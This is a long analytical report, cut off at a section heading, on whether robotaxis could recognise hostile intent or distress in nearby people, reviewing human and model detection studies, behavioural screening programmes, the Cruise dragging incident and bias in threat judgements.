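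The police officers predicted more of the crimes than the public did, mostly because they were more willing to predict a crime whether or not one was coming. There was weak evidence that they were also better at telling clips that led to a crime from clips that didn't, but only when the screen went black at the end. When the last frame stayed on screen for three seconds, the public did about as well as the officers. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson think that experienced officers look at the right part of the scene at the right moment, and that a frozen picture gives everyone else time to find it.

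Hostility is harder to recognise on a street than in these clips. The viewers knew they were looking for crimes, and half the clips led to one. The clips also stopped at the last possible moment. In one, a man has already pulled back his arm to throw a punch, and a car that recognised this would have well under a second to react.

The camera movements may also have helped, because an operator who zooms in on two men has probably already decided that they are worth watching. This cannot explain the whole result, since all the clips, including the harmless ones, had panning and zooming. A human driver's braking is the same kind of giveaway in the crossing datasets.

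Peng, Burling and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice*, used 36 clips. Nine showed the 16 seconds before a fight. The other 27 came from similar places and times of day, and showed confrontations that did not end in violence, people playing about, or nothing much happening. A robotaxi would need to make the same distinctions, since an argument or horseplay beside the car is no reason to drive away.

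The 11 operators in that experiment had watched about 10,000 hours of footage on average. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, they predicted violence better than novices. Peng and colleagues found that the operators' eyes also followed more similar paths than the novices' did, and that the operators were more likely to look at faces and clothing. This suggests that people learn something from long practice, though the experiment had only 21 participants. In another small experiment, cited by Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, 12 operators classified 55.5% of clips correctly and 12 novices 46.5%, both close to chance.

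Thieves may be easier for experienced officers to recognize. The British Psychological Society describes a test in which 315 people watched 12 videos, each with one to three thieves among 20 to 100 bystanders. Police officers and detectives did better than students and new recruits. Everyone made fewer false accusations in the later parts of each video, when they had seen more. Camera operators also seem to wait longer before judging ambiguous scenes, according to the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*. A robotaxi cannot wait as long if it is to leave before anyone surrounds it.

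People do much worse when the person they are watching has something to hide. Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues (2025) searched 14,812 records for experiments on whether officers can spot an imminent threat and found four that met their criteria (*The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*). In one, police officers and students had to choose which of two people was carrying an unstable device in a backpack, and were right exactly half the time. In another, officers were worse than students at telling who was hiding a handkerchief.

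Adiarte and colleagues describe Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's study as the only one of the four in which police clearly did better than the public, by 55.7% to 49.6%. But those figures are for choosing which of four crimes would come next, not for predicting whether a crime would happen.

Marchment and Gill, in *How robust is the evidence base for the human ability to recognise*, reviewed 11 studies and found accuracy at around chance, with no significant difference between experts and novices. These results seem worse than those for fights, most likely because the studies test different tasks. Two men squaring up to each other are not trying to hide it, and they have to move into position to fight. Someone carrying a hidden weapon has good reason to walk normally. A robotaxi might therefore get some warning of a drunken brawl beside it, but very little of a robber who walks calmly up to the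 door.

### Screening passengers at airports

From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, tried to detect hidden intent through a programme called SPOT. The programme deployed officers trained to look for signs of stress, fear or deception. An officer who saw enough of these signs sent the passenger for extra screening, and could then call the police. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports, and the programme had cost roughly $900 million.

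The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Aviation Security* (2013) that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or slightly better. It drew on four reviews covering more than 400 studies. The rate at which officers referred passengers for further screening varied widely between airports, and 21 of the 25 officers interviewed said that some of the signs they looked for were subjective.

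These figures are mostly about lying, which is not the same as planning an attack. A man who punches a car window, for example, isn't deceiving anybody. But SPOT was meant to find people who were hiding their plans, so the comparison is fair there.

A 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, found that SPOT officers identified more high-risk passengers, such as people with forged documents, than random selection did. GAO called the result inconclusive. The officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, so they may have examined them less carefully, and airports joined the study at different times of year. Even a sound result would have shown only that nervous people sometimes carry forged documents, not that officers could detect hostile intent.

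In the programme's early years, the officers pulled 152,000 people out of line, which led to about 1,100 arrests, or one for every 138 people. Most were for immigration violations or outstanding warrants, and none was for terrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Detecting a crime before it happens*. The officers also missed 16 travellers whom investigators later linked to terrorist plots, training or attacks.

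Terrorists are so rare that even a good programme might have caught none. The 16 misses are not conclusive either, since some of those travellers may have had nothing planned that day and no reason to look afraid. But a programme this expensive needs evidence that it works, and TSA could not produce it.

TSA later cut the programme's funding and shortened its list of signs to 36, which included how a passenger swallows and how wide their eyes are open. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list. Of these, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, screenshots of medical websites and the like. Only three of the 178 gave valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, so 28 of the 36 signs had none. Software trained on a similar list would have just as little evidence behind it.

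In British police guidance, ProtectUK tells the public that nobody can spot a hostile person from their appearance, age, ethnicity, gender or clothing, but that people can identify and report suspicious behaviour. A designer could use the same distinction. The experiments on fights give some support to the claim about behaviour, but the airport results suggest that "suspicious behaviour" has to mean something more definite than looking nervous.

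### Measuring the body

Homeland Security also paid for research into whether sensors could succeed where human observers had failed. By 2010 it had spent $20 million on detecting what it called "mal-intent". Researchers used cameras, low-powered lasers and other devices to measure fidgeting, pupil size, skin temperature and heart rate. They also tried the balance board from a Nintendo video game. The project's director of research told the Los Angeles Times that "there is no terrorist cue".

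The researchers therefore looked for changes instead of a fixed sign. A guard would ask a question, and software would compare the passenger's bodily signs, such as pulse, before and after it. This is a sensible way to allow for people who are nervous for innocent reasons. A grandmother who was afraid of flying would have a fast pulse throughout, so her fear wouldn't count against her.

But operators would also watch for people who did not react at all, since an attacker might have trained himself to stay calm. If a strong reaction and no reaction are both suspicious, only people who react moderately avoid suspicion, and somebody has to decide what counts as a moderate reaction for a stranger.

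Scientists were divided over the research. Gary Berntson of Ohio State University, who was sceptical at first, called it cutting-edge. Paul Ekman, the best-known researcher on facial signs of deceit, thought it probably wouldn't work in the field. A second project spent nearly $20 million studying very brief facial expressions in 275 videos of test interviews. Ekman called it a waste of time because not everyone who means harm shows such expressions. Bella DePaulo, who studies lying, doubted that any experiment could reproduce what a terrorist feels, because laboratory volunteers tell small lies and are not about to carry out a bombing.

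JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the evidence in 2008. It found no compelling evidence that observers could detect bodily signs of fear or nervousness from a distance in real operations, and no scientific evidence that such signs reveal future behaviour or intent. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program Only Slightly More Accurate Than A Coin Flip* (2013) quotes a passage from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that reports these findings.

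Detecting hostility would be harder for a robotaxi than for screeners at an airport, where passengers queue indoors under good light and answer questions one at a time. A man hitting the car's bonnet is moving in the dark, and the effort would raise anyone's pulse. Low blood sugar can also make a person sweat and tremble, so even perfect measurements of his body might not distinguish illness from rage.

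### Provoking a reaction

The most direct attempt to read hostile intent with robots was Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a programme run by the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DARPA's *URSA*, the programme aimed to separate hostile from innocent people in cities before any troops met them, with humans making the final decision on how to respond.

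URSA was designed to do more than watch. Drones and ground vehicles would give someone a small stimulus, such as a warning, and record how they reacted. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* sets out the example that DARPA gave in 2018:

1. A fixed sensor near a military base detects a person crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual footpaths.
2. A drone with a loudspeaker delivers a warning, and the person runs into a building.
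3. The system later detects someone leaving by a door at the far end, works out that it is the same person, and sends a second drone.
4. The person heads for a restricted area again. The second drone sets off a flash-bang, a device that makes a bright flash and a loud noise, at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning.
5. A third drone flies in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot on them. They keep walking at the same pace in the same direction.
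6. The system alerts a human supervisor, with a summary of the warnings and the person's reactions.

Soldiers at checkpoints already test a driver's intent by giving warnings and watching the response. In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, a senior official in DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, describes a van approaching a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour. The soldiers have 15 seconds to decide whether it holds explosives or children, and it looks the same from outside either way. So they put out a stop sign, then fire a flare, and perhaps warning shots. A driver who ignores one signal may not have seen it, but ignoring all of them is more worrying.

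Some research supports the idea that people can recognize hostility from someone's movement and appearance. Marchment and Gill report that observers distinguished hostile from innocent people more accurately when the people they watched had encountered security cues, which can make someone with a guilty secret behave differently.

Repeated warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, however. Suppose that a hostile person ignores each warning with a probability of 80% and a harmless one with a probability of 20%. Someone who ignores one warning is then four times as likely to do so if hostile, and someone who ignores three is 64 times as likely, provided that each reaction is independent of the others. Now suppose that 2% of harmless people will ignore every warning, because they are deaf, don't know the language or are in a psychotic episode. After n warnings the ratio is

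0.8ⁿ ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2ⁿ).

| Warnings ignored | Ratio if reactions are independent | Ratio if 2% of harmless people ignore every warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 256 | 19.0 |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. After three warnings, further ones add little evidence, because most of the harmless people still ignoring the drone will ignore anything it does. DARPA's example deals with part of this problem by using a voice, then a bang, then a laser dot. A deaf man would see the dot, though a man in a psychotic episode might mistake it for something else.

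The example also shows how easily a harmless reaction can look suspicious. The person runs into a building after the first warning, and the summary for the supervisor includes this. But Root said that a drone might advise people to go into the nearest building, so a frightened resident could follow that advice and look more suspicious as a result.

Root said that innocent suspects are often the angry ones under interrogation, because they are furious at being involved at all. Someone having a bad day, he said, might throw a rock at a drone that flew in their face. He accepted that the programme could terrorise the population and make things worse. A panel of lawyers, ethicists and other academics met quarterly to advise on the programme. "I'm not convinced that it's going to work," Root said, though he was convinced that someone should try.

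In 2020 DARPA asked for further ideas through a call named Non-Escalatory Engagement to Reduce Dimensionality (NEED). Route Fifty reports that the call was based on the view that AI could not tell threats from other people by passive observation alone. Applicants had to describe ten encounters between a vehicle and a member of the public that might reveal a threat such as an ambush or a planted bomb. For each, they had to estimate how much it would raise tension and say which reactions the vehicle could detect.

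In one example, a person sitting near a bus stop may be watching a possible target. An autonomous vehicle parks where it blocks their view. If they move to where they can see again, they may be a lookout, and if they stay put, they are probably waiting for the bus. This test is much gentler than a flash-bang, but people waiting for a bus also like to see it coming, so they may well move too.

DARPA set no target for accuracy. It planned to compare the new methods with people working unaided and with people using only passive detection software. This is a fair test of whether provoking a reaction helps. But unaided people are often close to guessing, so a system could do better than them and still be wrong most of the time.

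Marren and Williams, who took part in URSA, are far more confident than Root. They run a company that teaches people to read behaviour, and they said on their podcast that 18 months of work for the programme had shown that intent can be reliably predicted. They look for simple actions that they believe are common to all cultures, and for departures from what is normal in a place. They say that DARPA's new leadership agreed they had proved their point but wanted to give more weight to culture, and that the two left over this.

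They give no hit rate or false-alarm rate to support the claim, and they sell training in the method, though they may still be good at what they do. Their emphasis on what is normal in a place agrees with Marchment and Gill, who found that observers need to know the usual behaviour at each location. Robotaxis might have an advantage there, because a fleet that passes the same corner hundreds of times a day could learn that people always gather outside a certain bar at closing time and that nobody usually stands in the middle of the road.

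A robotaxi could speak to the man at the bonnet, which is the gentlest part of URSA's approach. His reply might not show whether he is hostile, because an attacker might swear, and so might a man who was ill and frightened.

### Fights already under way

Software is much better at recognising violence once it has begun. RWF-2000, a public dataset, has 2,000 five-second clips from surveillance cameras, half of them violent. The model published with it classified about 87% of the test clips correctly, and later models have passed 90%. UCF-Crime, another public dataset, has 1,900 longer videos, including some of assaults, robberies and vandalism.

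The violent clips in RWF-2000 show people fighting, whereas the viewers in Troscianko and colleagues' experiment never saw the first blow. The software's scores therefore don't mean that it can foresee a fight better than those viewers could. A fair comparison would require cutting the software's clips at the same point.

Recognising a violent act once it has begun is enough if the car only reports attacks to its operator's staff, but it may be too late if the car is meant to escape. A detector could still help if it spots a fight further up the street, or someone smashing up another robotaxi ahead, while the car has time to turn off.

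Weapons might give an earlier sign, since a man with a hatchet is worth avoiding before he swings it. Adiarte and colleagues describe automatic weapon detectors as a reliable support for surveillance, but say the detectors still struggle with small or partly hidden objects and in complicated scenes. A detector also has to distinguish attackers from carpenters carrying tools and from children carrying toys like the one that fooled Waymo's staff in San Mateo.

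Past behaviour may be a better guide than movement. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, compared 20 Twitter users who had insulted a robot's account with 20 who had written to one politely. The users who had insulted the robot were abusive in 15% of their other tweets, compared with 3% for the polite users. Strait and colleagues suggest that a robot could keep a record of people's behaviour and avoid those who are generally antisocial. However, insulting a robot online is very different from attacking a car, and a company would have to identify everyone its cars passed to use such a record on the street.

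Some robots already sort people's gestures into categories that include aggression. In *Hierarchical Intention-Aware Expressive Motion Generation for Humanoid Robots*, Bao, Pan and colleagues (2025) connected a humanoid robot to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI vision-language model. The model sorted a person's pose into one of six categories, rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and chose a gesture in reply. If the score was 4 or lower, the robot defaulted to a cautious response, such as crossing its arms.

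| Category | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greeting | 12 of 12 |
| Supportive | 5 of 8 |
| Neutral | 7 of 8 |
| Defensive | 12 of 13 |
| Ambiguous | 10 of 15 |
| Aggressive | 15 of 15 |

The model correctly identified all 15 aggressive poses, but the people were pretending to attack, for example by making fists and standing like boxers. Fifteen successes are also too few to establish a high success rate. A model that misses 18% of aggressive poses would still get 15 in a row right about one time in 20.

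The bigger gap is that none of the six categories included harmless poses such as dancing, shadow-boxing with a friend or waving both fists because a team had scored. The model misclassified 10 of the 56 non-aggressive poses. The scores don't show how many of these it mistook for aggression, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%.

This matters more than usual because the robot responds to aggression with a defensive block or a punch, which Bao and colleagues describe as showing that it is ready "to de-escalate or maintain safety". A small robot that punches the air at someone who is only play-fighting is unlikely to calm anybody down, whereas a robotaxi could at least stay where it was.

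Bao and colleagues also tested the model on ten difficult cases, with poor light, partly hidden people or very slight movements. It was right in four with only the picture, five with only words, and nine with both. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result agrees with research on lying, where Marchment and Gill report that untrained people are right 52% of the time when they can only see the speaker and 63% when they can only hear them. Most of the evidence on foreseeing violence comes from silent video, so a car that could listen to the man at the bonnet as well as watch him might do better than that evidence suggests.

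## Whether a machine can recognise a person in distress

Some people who need help look like attackers, as the man at the bonnet would if he were ill or trying to save the child. Others lie still after collapsing and can look like someone who is asleep, drunk or sunbathing. This is a problem for the view that a machine should respond only to visible acts, because an unconscious person performs none. The software would have to report posture, place and time instead, for example "adult lying across kerb, no movement for two minutes".

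### Emergencies and their look-alikes

Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, tested whether vision-language models can tell emergencies from harmless scenes that resemble them. They used GPT-4o to make 100 pairs of images. In one pair, the first image shows somebody who needs CPR, and the second shows a class practising CPR on a mannequin. The pairs cover medical emergencies (33), accidents and dangerous behaviour (35) and natural disasters (32). Three people had to agree on every image. Seventeen models then classified each scene as dangerous or safe.

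The models detected 70% to 100% of the emergencies but also classified 31% to 96% of the safe scenes as dangerous. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Emergencies caught, of 100 | Safe scenes called dangerous, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 54 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 66 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 80 | 31 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 70 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 100 | 96 |

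The false-alarm rates come from the supplement to *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2026). The main text gives lower rates for the three commercial models at the top of the table (38%, 39% and 42%), but these are inconsistent with the precision and recall it reports for the same models.

Some mistakes were visual. Models mistook ketchup for blood, and all 17 misjudged a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen. But in 88% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, the model had identified the objects correctly but exaggerated the risk. For example, one warned that a man harvesting carrots might be buried if the soil collapsed.

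GPT-4o is better at recognising distress than its false alarms suggest. Its main problem is that it raises the alarm too readily. Its d′, the score used earlier for people watching security footage, is about 1.95. That is roughly twice the score of the viewers who tried to foresee crimes, though the two tasks are very different. If we could freely adjust its threshold for raising the alarm, and the usual bell-curve assumptions held, its miss and false-alarm rates could both be about 16%.

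Choi and colleagues tried something similar by telling four models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. This reduced false alarms but increased misses. They also adjusted the cutoff for InternVL3 (8B) and concluded that false alarms still dominated, but their figures imply more misses than false alarms, about 37 versus 18 per hundred. If a company makes its software stricter after too many unnecessary ambulance calls, its cars could easily drive past people who need an ambulance.

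Choi and colleagues checked their results on 25 more pairs, this time of real photographs. The four models they tested on both sets again caught most emergencies and raised many false alarms. But only one of the 25 pairs shows a medical emergency, so this is very little evidence about recognising people who are ill.

### Right about the picture, wrong about the danger

A model may raise a false alarm because it misread the picture or because it drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, distinguished these errors using photographs of building sites. He removed the workers from each scene, then pasted the same worker back in twice, once close to an excavator and once well clear of it. He then asked two small open models whether the worker was in danger of being struck.

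Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly flagged 263 of the 355 safe scenes, and InternVL3.5-8B flagged all of them. Zhou then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to extract information from Qwen's internal activity. In 154 of its 263 false alarms (58.6%), Qwen answered "hazard" even though the probes found the worker, the excavator and the safe distance between them represented in its internal activity.

Qwen's scores help to explain this. A score above zero means "hazard". With nobody in the scene, the average was −0.79. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised it by 1.48, to 0.69, which was enough for an alarm. Moving the worker into the danger zone added only another 0.62, so having both a worker and an excavator in the scene mattered more than twice as much as the distance between them. A robotaxi's model that worked this way might raise an alarm about someone having a picnic well away from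 traffic, because the picture contained both a person on the ground and a road.

When Zhou used the probe's estimate of distance to correct the answers, specificity rose from 0.36 to 0.58 with no loss of sensitivity. But the probe was little better than chance on unedited photographs, so this correction is not ready for use at a real site.

Models can also recognise what an image shows but miss the danger in it. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) reports 78 cases in which one of three models judged an unsafe image to be safe. In 61 of them, the model had correctly answered a question about what the image showed, so a better camera would not have prevented the mistake.

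Asking models about danger and oddity separately may help. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, suspected that models confuse unusual scenes with dangerous ones, so they asked six models to label 610 images for each quality separately. The best models reached an F1 of 0.85 for danger and about 0.74 for oddity. On Choi and colleagues' images, asking for the two labels separately gave significantly more accurate answers than the original question. A car could similarly report "person lying in an unusual place" without claiming that the person is ill.

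### Newer models

Some newer models still give far too many false alarms. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tests whether models watching a video give warnings at the right time. The table shows how often each model gave at least one warning in clips where nothing dangerous happened.

| Model | 105 driving clips | 95 smart-home clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 19% |
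| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% |

This measure is strict, because a model that looks at a clip 30 times and wrongly warns 1% of the time will give at least one false warning in about a quarter of clips. Strictness doesn't explain the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 29 warnings per driving clip. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models tested, gave the fewest warnings of the four, but a model can also give few warnings because it misses real dangers.

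In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) found almost the opposite problem in a later model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. They work for Senecta, which is developing a fall monitor for people who live alone. A heat-sensing camera and a microphone record all the time. When they pick up a sudden noise or movement, the system sends a short clip to the model. If the model reports a fall, a speaker plays the question "Are you okay?"

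In a laboratory, the model detected 69% of falls staged by people whose recordings were not used to develop the instructions. It raised no false alarms in 499 clips without a fall, including many of people lying on the floor and getting up. These figures exclude scenes with beds, where the image was too coarse to distinguish the bed from the floor. In an occupied bedroom, the model raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life but detected only four of nine visible staged falls.

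Many of the misses came from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. In several cases the model described somebody losing balance and dropping, but did not label it a fall because of that rule. Without the sentence, the model caught 83% of the laboratory falls and all nine at home. It still raised no false alarms in a sample of ordinary clips, but it mistook two people who lay down on purpose for people falling. Anyone who installs such a system would need to test the wording in each room, much as they would a numerical threshold.

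The false alarm results from the bedroom test are encouraging, but the test covered only 76 hours, so the true rate could be as high as 1.2 a day. That would be 3,600 a day across a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. Laboratory results can also be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Two older kinds of detector caught 94% and 100% of the laboratory falls with very few false alarms, but raised 24 and 14 false alarms a day in the bedroom.

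The most worrying result for a robotaxi is that the model flagged none of the 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor. This was partly because the question covered only falls that happened during the clip. But a car will usually arrive after the fall, so its software needs to check whether anyone is down and unable to get up. It also needs to do this quickly. The bedroom clips typically took 21 seconds to process, and by then a car at 30 miles an hour would be nearly 300 metres past the casualty.

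Designers can also try to rule out misses and accept more false alarms. *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (Zapata, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that simulates a person walking towards each object they might be heading for. If any simulated path ends with the person tripping over something, the robot looks for a place to stand that would make them go round it. It was right in about 80% of 167 simulated runs and missed no dangers. However, the experiment assumed that people always take the risky path, which favours a robot that treats every possible accident as likely.

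### Two machines that failed to help

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at less than 8 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's recall notice, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

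The car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by staying still after hitting her until somebody had looked underneath, which would not have required it to recognise pain or fear. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars to make them more likely to do this. The case also counts against having cars drive away quickly from attackers. The car pulled over as a safety measure, and this injured the pedestrian because the software was wrong about where she was.

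The second failure happened in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, in 2019. When a fight broke out near a security robot made by Knightscope, a woman named Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button several times. It played a message telling her to step out of the way, then continued its patrol. The police chief later explained that the button was not yet connected to his department and that the calls went to Knightscope. A better detector would have made no difference, because pressing the button was already about as clear a signal as a person can give a machine.

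Many other misses probably go unrecorded. A robotaxi that drives past someone having a heart attack on the pavement has no collision to report. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, argue that a company's safety record should cover everyone its cars pass, as well as riders. Both led safety work at Lyft and now work for firms with an interest in the subject, but they are right that a crash rate cannot measure how often a car fails to respond to a casualty.

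### Riders who won't wake up

The most commonly reported false alarms come from inside the cars. Police and firefighters call riders who fall asleep "sleepers". Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days (Carlson and Lung, 2026, *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*).

A rider named Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute trip home from a party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers and finally called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

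The remote assistants who made these 911 calls could see the rider through cameras inside the car and speak to them. Better image recognition may not help much, because a sleeping rider and one who has taken an overdose can look the same on video. A taxi driver can shake a passenger's shoulder, but a remote assistant can't. When the rider doesn't respond, company rules often require a call to 911, and the emergency crew has to assume that the rider's life is in danger.

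Carlson and Lung describe incidents like these as a drain on city resources. If each of the Austin calls occupied one crew for half an hour, which is an invented figure, the total would be about 50 hours in nine months. A large city can absorb that, although the crew might be needed elsewhere during any of those half-hours. Calls will probably increase as the number of rides grows. A company could reduce the calls by sending its own roadside staff to knock on the window, but only if they could arrive about as quickly as an ambulance, because some of the riders may really be ill.

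### Asking whether someone needs help

If a car's software detects signs of possible distress, the car could slow down or stop where it is safe, play "Do you need help?" through an outside speaker, and connect a member of staff to listen to the answer. This costs almost nothing compared with sending an ambulance, so fairly frequent false alarms would be acceptable.

Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 people lying on the ground and 20 of them need an ambulance. With GPT-4o's error rates from the picture test, the software would flag about 20 people who need help and 529 who do not. It would be unreasonable to send an ambulance to all 549, but reasonable to ask each of them a question. Now suppose that 70% of the ill people stay silent when asked, compared with 30% of the others.

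| | Need an ambulance | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 529 |
| Silent when asked | 14 | 159 |
| Give some reply | 6 | 370 |

The figures for people on the ground and for silence are invented. Under these assumptions, when a flagged person doesn't reply, the chance that they need an ambulance rises from about 4% to 8%, which justifies having a staff member look at the video. But if the car left whenever someone replied, it would abandon six people who needed help.

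What the person says therefore matters a great deal:

| Response | Likely meaning | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "No, I'm fine" | Awake and probably well | May be confused or ashamed |
| "Call an ambulance" | Needs help | May be a prank or a trap |
| Slurred or muddled speech | Illness, drink or drugs | Which of them it is |
| A wave | Has noticed the car | "Go away" or "Come here" |
| Silence | Cannot or will not answer | Asleep, deaf or unconscious |

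*Ask Before It Tells* (Yoon, 2026) describes a bedside robot that asks before it raises an alarm. When the robot detects a sign such as staggering or clutching the chest, it shows a question for 2.5 seconds and waits eight seconds for a reply. If it gets none, it asks again, waits another eight seconds and then sends an alert. In tests the whole sequence took just under 22 seconds, a small delay compared with the time an ambulance takes to arrive.

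A robot cannot help people by asking a question if it never notices them. In 28 clips acted by one person, the best version would have asked a question in 12 of the 16 distress clips and, unnecessarily, in two of the eight normal ones. It recognised staggering every time but clutching the chest only one time in four. Two other versions had scored 98% and 95% on a standard collection of videos, but would have asked in only two and three of the 16 distress clips, respectively.

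Yoon's robot also treats a wave as a sign that all is well and cancels the alert. That might work at a bedside, where the person knows the robot, but someone waving at a car on the street may urgently want it to stop.

*From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for older people that relies more on what they say. The word "help" immediately starts an emergency response. A phrase such as "I feel dizzy" counts as partial evidence for ten seconds, and the robot combines it with what its camera detects. It also has HELP and OK buttons for people who cannot make themselves understood. The speech software recognises only English, which would be a serious limitation on most city streets.

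A robot also has to recognise when to stop offering help. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that deal with people, requires a robot to ask a short question when the need is unclear and to withdraw politely if the person refuses. This is right for most people, particularly disabled people whose ordinary movements a machine has mistaken for distress. But someone with very low blood sugar may insist he is fine when he needs help. A member of staff who hears him slur his words can keep talking to him or call an ambulance anyway.

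If staff call an ambulance, the car has to either stay or leave. A car that stays can shield a person lying in the road from traffic and give the crew an exact location, but it can also get in the crew's way. Texas is introducing rules that require driverless fleets to have emergency response plans, after robotaxis there blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A car that stops to help should therefore leave room for the ambulance, and staff should be ready to move the car as soon as the crew asks.

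## Who is wrongly taken for a threat

The false-alarm rates used so far are averages. A detector that flags 5% of harmless people overall might flag 3% in one group and 20% in another, and the person who reviews its alerts might widen the gap. Bias can also enter earlier, when a detector misses some people, when annotators see anger in some faces but not in others, or when a model learns to treat a neighbourhood, a time of day or a hooded top as a sign of danger.

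### People the detector misses

Software has to detect people before it can judge their intent. *Bias Behind the Wheel* tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that their miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that standard detectors were less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines pose and hidden body parts, which could matter for wheelchair users and people sitting on the pavement.

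Skin tone is hard to study because street cameras often don't show it clearly. *InsightBoard* (2026), which presents a tool for spotting unequal errors while a model trains, used a sample of driving images in which 2,883 skin-tone labels were "light", 847 were "dark" and 6,614 (64%) were "unknown". An audit of skin tone would have to leave out most of that sample, probably including many of the people filmed at night.

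Late detection mainly endangers the person the car has missed. But if the software first detects someone only two metres from the car, a hostility detector could mistake their sudden appearance for a rush at the door.

### Judgements that go into the labels

To train a hostility detector, people would have to label recordings as hostile or harmless, and their judgement may depend on who is in them. *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) cites earlier research in which ambiguous behaviour seemed more threatening when a Black person did it. Both Black and White participants judged it this way, so a more diverse team of annotators might not solve the problem.

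Other experiments ask people only to recognise a weapon. In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne showed participants a Black or White face for a fifth of a second, followed by a gun or a tool. They recognised guns faster after a Black face. When they had only about half a second to answer, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

Payne's two experiments had only 31 and 32 participants. Rivers (2017), in *The Weapons Identification Task*, analysed 15 published results on speed and 33 on errors, including Payne's own, and found no sign that journals had published only the successes. He then repeated both experiments with 82 students and found the same effect. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* reports the effect with older men's faces too. But in *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, the race of the face made no difference,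 although participants mistook harmless objects for weapons more often than they mistook weapons for harmless objects.

*The Police Officer's Dilemma* used a video game. A man appeared in a street scene holding a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and players had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In the version with a deadline of 0.63 seconds, 39 students made the following errors:

| Errors per 20 pictures | White men | Black men |
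|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed man | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Did not shoot an armed man | 2.46 | 1.48 |

The students could tell guns from other objects equally well whichever man held them, with a d′ of about 2.5 for both groups. The difference was in how much evidence they needed before shooting. Psychologists measure this threshold as

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) ÷ 2,

where a lower score means a greater readiness to shoot. It was 0.03 for White men and −0.24 for Black men.

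Software trained on such judgements could pass an audit that compared only AUC. AUC does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so it could be the same for both groups even if one had many more false alarms.

The result for unarmed men is less secure than the table suggests. The figures leave out six pictures that misled many players, including one in which a stripe on a man's shorts looked like a gun. With those pictures included, the racial difference for unarmed men was no longer significant. *Pulling away from the trigger*, a larger and more recent experiment, also found no racial difference for unarmed men, although players were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed White men. The experiments are fairly good evidence that race affects how people judge threats, but weaker evidence that it causes more false alarms, in which people shoot someone who is unarmed.

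### Neighbourhood as a stand-in

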